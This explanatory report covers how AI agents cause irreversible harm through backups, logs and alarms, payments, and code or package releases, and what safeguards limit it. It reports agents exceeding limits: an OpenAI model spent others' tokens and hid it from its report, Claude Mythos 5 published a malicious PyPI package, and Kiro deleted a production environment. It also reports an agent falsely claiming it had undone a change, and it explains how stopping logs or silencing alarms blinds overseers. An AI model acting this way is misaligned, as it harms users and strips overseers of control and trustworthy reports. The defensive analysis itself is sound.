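In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed the production company Mastiff for letting the agent into its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). Euronews, citing Aftonbladet, put the loss at hundreds of days of work (*Did an AI agent delete an entire season*, 2026).

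Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that someone had deleted the show by mistake and a backup had failed, with no AI involved. The case should not count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027. Raw material can serve as a backup, but rebuilding the finished product from it can take almost as much work as making the original.

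### Why backups disappear with the data

A backup protects against a broken disk even if the same command can delete both the backup and the original. Many backup systems date from a time when broken disks were the main worry.

Some providers delete backups along with the data they copy. By default, a single request to delete a database on RDS, AWS's managed database service, also deletes its automated backups. The customer can ask to keep them, and manual snapshots survive. The default makes commercial sense, since most people who delete a database don't want to keep paying for copies of it. AWS told Grigorev that it had received a request to delete everything.

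Other backups share a folder, a tool or a credential with the original. Synchronised folders are a common trap, because the service copies deletions to every device, as it does edits. Dropbox's version history saved Baude's notes, which synchronisation alone would not have done.

A distant backup can also be lost with the original if both are encrypted with the same key, because deleting that key makes both unreadable. AWS therefore waits 7 to 30 days before deleting an encryption key that it manages for a customer, and an administrator can cancel the deletion during that time.

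### Deletion protection, locked backups and separate accounts

Deletion protection is a setting that blocks the deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev has since enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. If it had been on in AWS that night, the destroy command would have failed when it reached the database. He acknowledges that anyone with the right access can still turn it off from the command line.

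On RDS, the permission to turn off deletion protection is the same one used to change a database's other settings, so an agent that maintains databases may well have it. Such an agent needs two calls instead of one to delete a protected database. The extra step is enough to stop most accidents, including a clean-up that covers more than intended, but it is weaker against an agent that treats the refused deletion as an obstacle and turns the protection off. Prisma's experience suggests some agents will do this.

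A locked backup offers stronger protection because it can't be changed or deleted for a fixed period. On S3, AWS's file-storage service, this feature is called Object Lock and has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete the locked copy, but in compliance mode nobody, including the account's root user, can delete it or shorten the period. The only way to delete it before the period ends is to close the whole AWS account.

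AWS Backup, which manages copies from several AWS services, has a similar lock for a whole store of backups. In compliance mode, the customer has a grace period of at least three days to cancel the lock before it becomes permanent. The grace period is justified because a customer who mistakenly chooses a ten-year lock can't undo it later and has to pay for the storage until it ends. A locked copy also makes it hard to comply with a legitimate request to erase someone's personal data.

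Ordinary versioning, which Grigorev enabled for his new S3 backups, is less strict. Deleting a file leaves its older versions in place, but a credential with permission to delete versions can remove those too.

A third defence is to keep copies in a separate account. A credential for the production account gives no access to the backup account unless someone grants it. The production account can be allowed to add copies there but not delete them, and the copies should be encrypted with a key that production cannot delete. This defence fails if the agent uses an administrator login that can access both accounts. A separate backup account would probably have helped Grigorev, whose agent worked with his production AWS account. He is considering separate accounts for development and production.

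He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and instead reviews each plan and runs it himself. In the Rootly interview he argues that limiting access matters more than blocking every dangerous command. The cases here support his view. The harmful commands included a database comparison and a script that the agent had written minutes earlier, and anyone writing a list of forbidden commands would have had to anticipate both.

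Testing backups can reveal a failed one before anyone needs it. Every night, Grigorev's system now builds a new database from the latest automated backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that it contains readable data. It then keeps that database, switched off, until the next night's replacement is ready.

### Who can stop a log or silence an alarm

If an agent turns off a log, everything keeps working and nobody may notice until they need the record, whereas someone soon notices a deleted production database because the website goes down.

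Companies rely on audit logs, also called audit trails, and application logs, which show what the software was doing. Alarms send a message when measurements taken from either kind of log, or from the machines, look wrong. On AWS, CloudTrail provides the audit trail, while CloudWatch stores logs and runs alarms.

| AWS permission | What one call can do | What nobody can recover later |
|---|---|---|
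| StopLogging | Stop a trail until someone restarts it | Some events during the gap, such as reads of stored files |
| PutEventSelectors | Leave a type of event out of a trail | Events of that type until someone corrects the setting |
| PutRetentionPolicy | Shorten the time for which CloudWatch keeps a set of logs | Entries older than the new limit, usually within three days |
| DeleteLogGroup | Delete a set of logs | Every entry in it, unless a copy exists |
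| DisableAlarmActions | Leave an alarm running but stop its messages | The time in which someone could have responded |

Administrators often hold these permissions for good reasons. Logs cost money to store, and noisy alarms lead people to ignore later ones. An agent could also reduce logging or monitoring without wanting to hide anything. An agent asked to cut the cloud bill could reasonably propose keeping logs for a week instead of a year, and one doing maintenance could silence some alarms and then stop or crash before turning them back on.

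Changing a logging setting can permanently lose records, even though another call can restore the setting. No one can later record events that the system missed, and raising the retention limit from a week back to a year does not recover entries the system has already erased. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its worst effect, so stopping a trail is R4 if anything worth recording happens during the gap and no other record captures it.

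Cloud providers keep some records that customers cannot turn off. AWS CloudTrail holds a 90-day history of management events, which are changes to the account and its resources, even when no trail is running. Google Cloud always records administrative changes and keeps them for 400 days. An investigator can usually use these histories to find out who stopped a trail, but they mostly leave out access to the data itself. If an agent reads customer files while the trail is off, the company may never learn which files it read, and so may not know which customers to inform.

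### When nobody notices in time

When alarms are off, a reversible deletion can become permanent before anyone notices it, with no further action by the agent. Suppose a company has set the AWS Recycle Bin to keep deleted volumes for one day. At 6 p.m. on Friday, an agent doing maintenance silences the alarms and deletes a volume it thinks is unused. An administrator could restore the volume until 6 p.m. on Saturday, but without an alarm, the first person to notice may be someone who opens a broken report on Monday morning. By then the deletion has gone from R3 to R4, and the audit trail is useful only for confirming what happened.

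Deleting an encryption key carries the same risk over a longer period. AWS recommends setting an alarm that goes off if any program tries to use the key during the waiting period before its deletion, because such an attempt suggests someone still needs it. If an agent has silenced that alarm, the only remaining warning is failed requests in a log, and the data encrypted with the key becomes permanently unreadable when the period ends.

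An undo window helps only if the company notices the problem before the window closes, so seven days with a working alarm may be safer than thirty days when nobody is monitoring.

### Protecting the record

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. On AWS, a company can do this by storing its CloudTrail files in S3 with Object Lock in compliance mode. On Google Cloud, an administrator can permanently lock a log bucket so that nobody can shorten its retention period. CloudTrail can also produce signed hourly summaries that reveal whether someone has altered or removed a log file, but they cannot restore it. These measures cover only existing entries, so an agent with permission to stop the trail can still prevent new ones from being recorded.

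**Logs in another account.** AWS CloudTrail lets a company create one trail that records activity in all its accounts and sends the log files to an account reserved for logs. Users in the ordinary accounts can see the trail but cannot stop it or change what it records. An agent with full administrative rights in a production account therefore cannot switch off this record of its actions. CloudTrail usually delivers events within minutes, so few undelivered events are in the production account at any moment.

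**Organisation-wide prohibitions.** AWS also offers service control policies, which limit what anyone in an account may do. A policy that forbids stopping or deleting trails applies even to an account's root user. The company can also forbid shortening log retention and disabling important alarms. These policies do not restrict the management account, from which the company controls all the others, which is a strong reason to keep agents out of it.

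Prohibitions of this kind have drawbacks. If nobody in an ordinary account can change log retention, someone else has to handle the legitimate requests, and teams under pressure may ask for exceptions. A company might reasonably impose a company-wide ban on stopping the audit trail, which hardly anyone needs to do, and leave developers free to manage the logs of their test systems.

**Alerts when logging stops.** GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, reports when someone disables a trail. It receives its own copy of the management events, so it still works after the trail stops. By default it rates this finding low severity, so a team that looks only at serious findings could miss it. The company should raise the priority and send the alert to someone outside the account where the agent works.

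Missing data should trigger an alert too. If a server stops sending measurements, a CloudWatch alarm by default only reports insufficient data, but an administrator can configure it to sound. A separate system can check for a small test message every few minutes and call someone when one fails to arrive, which also catches the case where the alarm itself is gone. Researchers have found that AI agents can sometimes evade monitoring, so a company also needs access limits that don't depend on it.

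## Moving money

A company can restore a deleted database from its own copy, but once a payment arrives, someone else has the money. Whether the payer can get it back depends largely on how the agent paid. A bank may reverse a card purchase weeks later, while a cryptocurrency transfer can become final within seconds.

### Four ways an agent can pay

An agent that controls a logged-in user's browser can buy things with a saved card. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) warns that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires.

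An agent with a payment-service key can move money without using a browser. Refunds can't exceed the original charges, but if the key also allows payouts to the bank accounts of suppliers or sellers, the agent can send any amount up to the balance held with the service.

A trading account is risky even if the agent can't withdraw money, because the agent can still buy too much or sell too cheaply. US stock exchanges can cancel a trade made at a clearly erroneous price, but the broker normally has to ask within 30 minutes, and an ordinary bad trade doesn't qualify.

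A cryptocurrency wallet's private key is used to sign its transfers. Anyone who has the key can move everything in the wallet, and no bank checks the request first. Any limit has to come from the wallet's code or from software between the agent and the key.

### When a payment becomes final

The table gives the position in the United States.

| Payment | When it becomes final | Who can reverse it | How long they have |
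|---|---|---|---|
| Card | When the time for disputes runs out | The card's issuer, if the payer has valid grounds | Usually 60 days from the statement by law, often longer under the card network's rules |
| Bank debit | When the time for returns runs out | The payer's bank, if the debit was unauthorised | About 60 days for consumers, two banking days for businesses |
| Wire | At once | Nobody, though the recipient can send the money back | No reversal period |
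| Instant transfer | Within seconds | Nobody, though the sender's bank can ask for a return | No reversal period |
| Blockchain transfer | When the network has confirmed it, which takes from seconds to about an hour | Nobody, though some token issuers can freeze tokens | No reversal period |

When someone pays by card or bank debit, the payee's side requests the money, and the banks have standing procedures for returning it if the request was wrong. The rules of ACH, the US network for bank debits, also let a company reverse its own mistaken entry, such as one for the wrong amount, within five banking days. In the euro payments area, consumers have eight weeks to claim a refund of a direct debit, even one they authorised, without giving a reason.

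These procedures are poorly suited to an agent's mistakes. Regulation E, the federal rule that covers consumers' debit card payments and other electronic transfers, protects consumers against unauthorized transfers. But it generally excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card or login to, and it is unclear how this exclusion applies to software. Credit cards give consumers more grounds for a dispute, including goods that never arrived.

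Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". For trading agents, Y100 FM's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that the user is responsible. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel PYMNTS covered argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, but shoppers can't yet rely on this proposal.

Wire transfers are much harder to reverse. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs a wire system called Fedwire, and the Federal Reserve Banks' *Fedwire® Funds Service* describes settlement as "immediate, final and irrevocable". Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, treat the receiving bank as paid once the Federal Reserve credits its account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first. According to Increase, a company that provides banking services to software developers, money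 can come back only through a new wire.

The same regulation gives the sending bank 30 days to tell the Federal Reserve about an unauthorised or wrongly executed order. This won't normally help with an agent's error, because if an agent with a valid login types $50,000 instead of $5,000, the bank has authorised the order and the Federal Reserve has executed it correctly. A wrong number can also send a wire to the wrong bank. The Federal Reserve may rely on the number that identifies the recipient's bank even if the order names a different bank, and it has no duty to look for a mismatch.

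Instant transfers are also final. Lead Bank, a US bank, says that FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant system, and its private counterpart RTP settle payments of up to $10 million in seconds at any hour. Neither supports reversals, only requests for a return. Under eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), the recipient's bank must pay the recipient immediately after accepting the order. It can ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe the recipient isn't entitled to the money, but it will seldom have reason to suspect a payment from a genuine account with a valid login.

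On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, there is usually no institution to ask to reverse a payment. The issuers of some tokens, such as the dollar-backed USDC, can freeze them at a particular address, which stops the recipient from spending them but doesn't by itself return them.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, a card purchase is usually R3 for the agent because a bank has to decide any dispute. Wires, instant transfers and blockchain transfers are R3 if the payer can find the recipient and has a way to get the money back, and R4 if not.

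### What happened to Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of LOBSTAR, a cryptocurrency named after it. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's owner, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), describes the incident. Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, an X account, and the ability to trade tokens. Strangers then created LOBSTAR and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

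The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded the 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new session, which wiped the agent's working memory. At his request, the agent read its old conversations and resumed its former habits, but it did not learn that it already owned about 52 million LOBSTAR tokens. A user then asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

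Reports differ on how much the tokens were worth. Pash puts the sum at about $450,000, and Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts it at $441,788. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, gives roughly $250,000 at the time of the transfer. ForkLog (2026) reports that the price began to rise rapidly soon afterwards, which probably explains most of the gap. The tokens would have sold for less than any of these figures, because selling so many at once pushes the price down. According to Whale Alert, the recipient sold part of them for about $40,000.

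There is no sign that the recipient returned any of the tokens. Pash says the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, but that money came from fees on other people's trades, which the publicity had increased.

Explanations of the cause differ too. One X user, quoted by ForkLog, suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but put the decimal point three places off. MolTrust, a software vendor, blames code that confused the recipient's address with the amount. Pash's explanation is more convincing because he could see the agent's records and his account explains why the agent sent its entire balance. A decimal error would have matched that balance only by coincidence. Still, Pash is the only source for the details, and the agent earned fees from the attention.

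Pash at first suspected an attack. He also thought the story about the uncle was made up, and if so, the user was trying to cheat the agent out of about $320. The agent sent the rest by mistake, which better fraud detection would not have prevented. A $500 limit per transfer would have blocked the whole transfer, whatever the cause.

### Spending someone else's tokens

An agent can also deliberately spend money without permission. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that had to get a trading app running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. On June 26, 2026, after failing to get free test tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work as passwords, were public. It found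 a wallet with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees.

The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission and decided that the public phrase and the tokens' low real-world value made the spending acceptable. "Robbed" is a strong word for tokens worth so little, but the model left the spending out of its final report, so OpenAI discovered it only on September 25, in an audit. If this had been a consumer's card payment, the usual 60 days for a dispute might well have passed by then.

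### How much can leave before someone notices

A simple formula gives the most that an agent can lose through repeated payments:

*L* = min(*B*, *c* × *n*)

Here *B* is the balance the agent can spend, *c* is the cap on each payment, and *n* is the number of payments it makes before someone stops it.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers from an account holding $80,000, with a cap of $500 per payment. At 6 p.m. on Friday, it fails to register that a payment has gone through and starts resending it every minute. The last column of the table adds a cap of $2,000 per calendar day.

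| Someone notices after | Payments attempted | Loss with the $500 cap alone | Loss with the daily cap as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 hour | 60 | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| 63 hours (Monday, 9 a.m.) | 3,780 | $80,000 | $8,000 |

With only the $500 cap on each payment, the account is empty after 160 payments, at 8.40 p.m. on Friday, because the agent can repeat the mistake as fast as the payment system accepts orders. The daily cap limits the loss to $2,000 on each of the four days the error affects. It would do so even without the per-payment cap, but a single wrong payment could then use up the whole day's allowance.

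The total an agent can send depends on both the size of the spending limit and whether it applies to each payee or to all payees combined. In the payment controls that Dakota documents, each approved payee has a separate budget unless the user sets an overall ceiling. With ten payees and $2,000 a day for each, the agent could send $20,000 a day. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee.

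The formula also assumes that the balance doesn't refill. If a wallet refills automatically from a card, *B* is the card's credit limit. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio. The agent paid for its use of AI models from a prepaid wallet, which charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. It spent $1,000 over a weekend before he noticed, though Jenkins considers an occasional surprise of this size worth it.

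### Payees, single-use cards, approvals and delays

A list of approved payees prevents payments to strangers, provided the agent cannot edit it. The agent can still overpay an approved supplier or pay it twice, although a regular supplier is more likely to return the money. Such a list would not have worked for Lobstar Wilde, which was meant to give money to strangers.

A single-use card is a card number that the issuer closes after one purchase and often caps at a set amount. It sets *n* to 1, so the most the agent can lose is the cap. This protection disappears if the agent can also create new cards, because it can then make any number of payments.

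For larger sums, many companies require a second approval, in which one user prepares a payment and another releases it. An agent can safely prepare the payment if it can't access the second user's login. Many consumers seem to want a similar check. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that shoppers still want to make the final click themselves.

Delaying a payment leaves time to cancel it, but only if the delay comes before the payment enters the banking system. The Federal Reserve's rules for Fedwire and FedNow bar banks from submitting an order for execution on a later day, unless the Federal Reserve agrees in writing. The company or its bank therefore has to hold the order. Someone also has to review the held payments, and holding them all removes the benefit of an instant transfer.

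### Signed records of what the user authorised

A bank can see what an agent spent but usually can't see what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, addresses this with "mandates", digitally signed records that shops and payment companies can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which shows the shop that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

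If the user is present, they see the final order on a screen that no AI model controls and sign both mandates. If the user is absent, they sign "open" mandates in advance to set limits. The agent later finds something to buy and signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check the purchase against the user's limits, using ordinary code rather than an AI model, and return signed receipts.

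AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists possible limits, including a range for each payment, a total budget, approved payees and a range of dates. One sample mandate allows up to $200 at a single shop and expires after an hour, and the agent uses it for a $199 purchase. But the budget is optional. A user who lets the agent reuse a mandate on demand, with a cap per payment but no budget or maximum number of payments, has the same problem as with the $500 cap. The budget also works only if whoever checks it keeps a running total.

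Units are another possible source of error. AP2 defines the per-payment maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50. A developer who copied the example could easily set a limit a hundred times too low or too high.

AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it cannot approve several purchases with the same mandate. This rule relies on the agent to comply, though AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. It gives firm protection only if the shop or payment company also refuses the second attempt.

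Aashis Luitel describes a test case in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop accepts the order because the user approved the agent's access weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never leaves the AI provider's system. A shop that follows AP2 would refuse the order without a valid Checkout Mandate, but a shop that accepts an ordinary login would not. If the software turns "do not buy" into a $30 limit, the user has to spot the mistake before signing, or the mandate will count as evidence against them.

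AP2 leaves the procedure for settling disputes to others. The AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require records that connect the user's request to the shop's order and the final charge.

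The card networks have their own schemes. *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports additions to Mastercard's Agent Pay programme. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Mastercard and Visa are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Identifying an agent helps to exclude impostors, but the agent in the shirt example was genuine.

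Zinc's *What Is AP2?* compares AP2 with ACP, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. With ACP, the agent can give a shop a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount. Another protocol, x402 from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent request a web service and pay for it in the same request, usually in dollar-backed stablecoins. Those payments settle on a blockchain, so a signed mandate could prove that the agent had exceeded its limits but could not recover the money.

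## Releasing code to production and to the public

A code change normally passes through several systems before it reaches customers, and any of those systems could stop a bad change. But many teams have automated most of the steps, so an agent that can save an edit where the automation will pick it up may be able to change the live product with no further action. Publishing code for strangers to download takes fewer steps, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

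### From an edit to live use

Suppose an agent edits the checkout page of an online shop. The developers keep the code in a Git repository, which records every version. The repository has branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and the shop runs whatever is on the main branch.

| Step | What happens | What opens it | Do teams automate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Git records the edit on the developer's machine | Write access to the files | Often, since coding agents can commit as they work |
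| Push | Git sends the commit to the shared repository | A saved login or token for the site that hosts the code | Often |
| Merge | The host adds the change to the main branch | Permission to write to that branch | Sometimes, once the tests pass |
| Automated tests | A build service runs the code and checks the results | Nothing more, because a push or merge starts the tests | Nearly always |
| Deployment | The build service installs the new version on the live servers | A deployment credential, which the build service usually stores | Often, straight after a merge |

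On a team that deploys automatically, the build service holds the deployment credential and releases whatever reaches the main branch, so an agent with permission to merge can change the live product without holding the credential itself. Tests may catch a mistake, but only of a kind that someone thought to test for, and an agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests too.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case from September 2025. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a settings file anyway, and the system would not start. It also added a software library without checking that the library worked on those servers, and pushed code before the developer had verified it. The live system crashed, and the developer had to restore the earlier version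 in a hurry. The agent also claimed to have undone its change to the settings file when it had not.

This is one of 547 safety failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed among 16,586 problem reports on GitHub. They rated 326 of the failures high or critical, and over 65% arose during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. The figures don't measure how often agents fail, because people seldom file a report when everything goes well.

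### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback puts the previous version of the code back on the servers. It often takes one command, since Git still has the old version. But it doesn't undo anything the new version did while it was running, such as changing data, sending messages or turning customers away.

In a hypothetical company with 60,000 subscribers, the database stores the date each subscriber has paid through. An agent simplifies the code by replacing the date with a yes-or-no entry called "active". This requires a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. The script fills in the new entry and deletes the dates within seconds, but it wrongly marks 3,000 subscribers with annual plans as inactive. The tests passed because the test database contained only monthly plans.

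The new version goes live at 10:00. It locks out the 3,000 subscribers and starts sending them emails, 300 a minute, saying that their subscriptions have ended. Meanwhile, other customers make four payments a minute. At 10:10 someone notices and rolls back the code.

The old code needs the dates, which no longer exist, so it now fails for all 60,000 subscribers. The team can restore the database from a snapshot taken just before 10:00, but that would erase everything customers did in the next ten minutes.

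| What the ten minutes changed | Number | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment dates deleted | 60,000 | Restoring the snapshot |
| Payments missing from the snapshot | 40 | Copying them back from the payment processor's records |
| Subscribers locked out | 3,000 | Restoring the dates, though some may have gone elsewhere |
| Emails sent | 3,000 | A second email, which some people won't read |

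If the latest snapshot were from midnight, the team would have to copy back 2,440 payments at the same rate. The emails alone put the release in R4, regardless of the snapshot's age.

A more careful team would split the migration into two releases. The first would add the new entry and keep updating the dates, and the second would delete the dates about a week later, once the new version had proved reliable. If the team rolled back during that week, the dates would still be there, though the 3,000 emails would still have gone out.

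Costs can also remain after a rollback. In another case that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, Claude Code set up a development database on a $375-a-month plan. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Deleting the database would stop further charges but would not refund the earlier ones.

### Kiro and Amazon's outages

The AWS disruption of December 2025 lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which a service runs. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another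 Amazon coding tool, and quoted a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Deleting and recreating an environment is often sensible in testing, where a script can rebuild everything and nobody is waiting. In production, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon blamed misconfigured access and said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer in one of its two regions in mainland China. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also said that no customer contacted it about the interruption, and that the report of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". It had earlier made a narrower claim to the Financial Times, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

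The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, while the newspaper's sources describe what Kiro did. In its statements, Amazon neither denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment nor says how long the interruption lasted. If Kiro asks for approval before acting by default, someone either approved the deletion or had turned off the approval requests. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the second. Amazon's new peer-review rule would help in either case.

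*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website within a week in March 2026. One of them kept shoppers from paying or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The first listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor, and the second left this out. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

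Amazon's explanation is too short to show how much AI contributed, and the six-hour outage may have had nothing to do with AI. If the explanation is right, restricting the tool's permissions would not have helped, because the engineer made the change. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* quotes a more useful admission that Amazon's systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

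### Publishing to strangers

A package is software that other programs can include, and a registry is a public site where anyone can download packages. Publishing a new version takes one command and a token. Many programs fetch the newest version of every package they use, so a faulty release can reach thousands of machines before its author notices the fault.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows how quickly a bad release can spread. PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the main registry for Python packages. In March 2026, harmful versions of LiteLLM, a popular package, appeared there after a token leaked. The first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI quarantined the versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes, but by then they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times, or nearly 800 times a minute. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the latest version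 automatically. People carried out this attack, but an agent's faulty release of the same package would spread just as fast.

Registries differ in what they let an owner take back. The table draws on the rules of npm, the main JavaScript registry; *crates.io* (Bieniek, 2025) for Rust; *Immutability of Published Components* (Sonatype) for Java; and *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) for PyPI.

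| Registry | When an owner can delete a package | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, it must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week | Deprecating it, which shows a warning to anyone who installs it |
| PyPI | At any time | Yanking a release, which hides it from most new installations |
| crates.io | Within 72 hours. After that, only if it has a single owner, fewer than 500 downloads for each month since publication and no other package depending on it | Yanking |
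| Maven Central | Never | Publishing a corrected version |

The limits protect people whose software depends on a package. In July 2022, the maintainer of a Python package called atomicwrites deleted it without realising that this would also delete every earlier release. Other projects broke, and PyPI's administrators had to restore the package by hand. An agent using an owner's login could make the same mistake. Woodruff and Challande proposed a 72-hour limit for PyPI, but withdrew the proposal in September 2025 because the process for changing Python standards seemed the wrong place to decide PyPI's policy.

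Even an immediate deletion removes only the registry's copy. According to an old npm support post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, several thousand mirrors copy each public package within two or three seconds. Yanking a version is weaker still, because it does not affect direct downloads or projects already locked to that version, according to the manual for Cargo, Rust's package tool. Publishing a package is therefore R4 under Waghmare and Sufi's rule for disclosures, however quickly the owner deletes it.

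### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

An agent doesn't need a company's token to publish, because anyone can open an account on PyPI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so during a test of its hacking ability. The task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had set no limits on where it could look. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test, and a misconfiguration gave the model access to the real internet.

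The model decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI to reach its target. It spent most of the run trying to open an account and succeeded with a disposable email address, a kind that PyPI now rejects. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

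Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. In July, Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and found that the model had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning by explaining away evidence that did not suit its task.

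The September investigation supports the change. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged this in about 1% of its steps. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. It stopped using its original route only when told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload instead.

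Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. That is reasonable, but one of its findings could well apply to ordinary work. When researchers reminded the model which systems were within its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the harmful action. An instruction given at the start of a long run may have little effect by the time the agent is ready to publish.

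### Protected branches and required review

A code host blocks changes to a protected branch until they meet set conditions, typically passing tests and approval from another person. The agent can still edit, commit and push to its own branch, so the restriction hardly slows its work. If a team deploys from the main branch, protecting that branch this way also means a person must approve the agent's changes before they reach customers.

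Many hosts let administrators bypass the conditions, so an agent working under an administrator's login may be able to bypass them too. If the agent has its own account, the developer who gave it the task may count as the second person, so nobody else looks at the change. The host should cancel an approval when new commits arrive, because otherwise the agent could add code after the review.

None of this helps if the agent has a credential that can change production directly. Kiro appears to have had one, and deleting an environment through a cloud login doesn't require merging any code.

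### Releasing to 1% of customers first

In a gradual rollout, a company gives the new version to a small share of customers and waits before giving it to more. If it has 60,000 customers, a first stage of 1% reaches 600 of them. A fault that locks out one customer in 20 would then affect about 30 people instead of 3,000.

A small first stage can miss rarer faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of customers, the chance that at least one of *n* customers in the first stage runs into it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes that all 600 customers in the first stage use the service before the next stage begins.

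| Customers the fault affects | Affected in a full release | Expected in the first stage | Chance that the first stage includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3,000 | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 0.06 | 6% |

A staged release also depends on someone noticing the fault. For about two weeks in August 2026, some PyPI users had trouble downloading files. PyPI traced one cause to Fastly, the company that delivers its files, where a small first-stage release had disrupted a single machine. The small scale protected most users but made the fault hard to find until one user's report narrowed it down.

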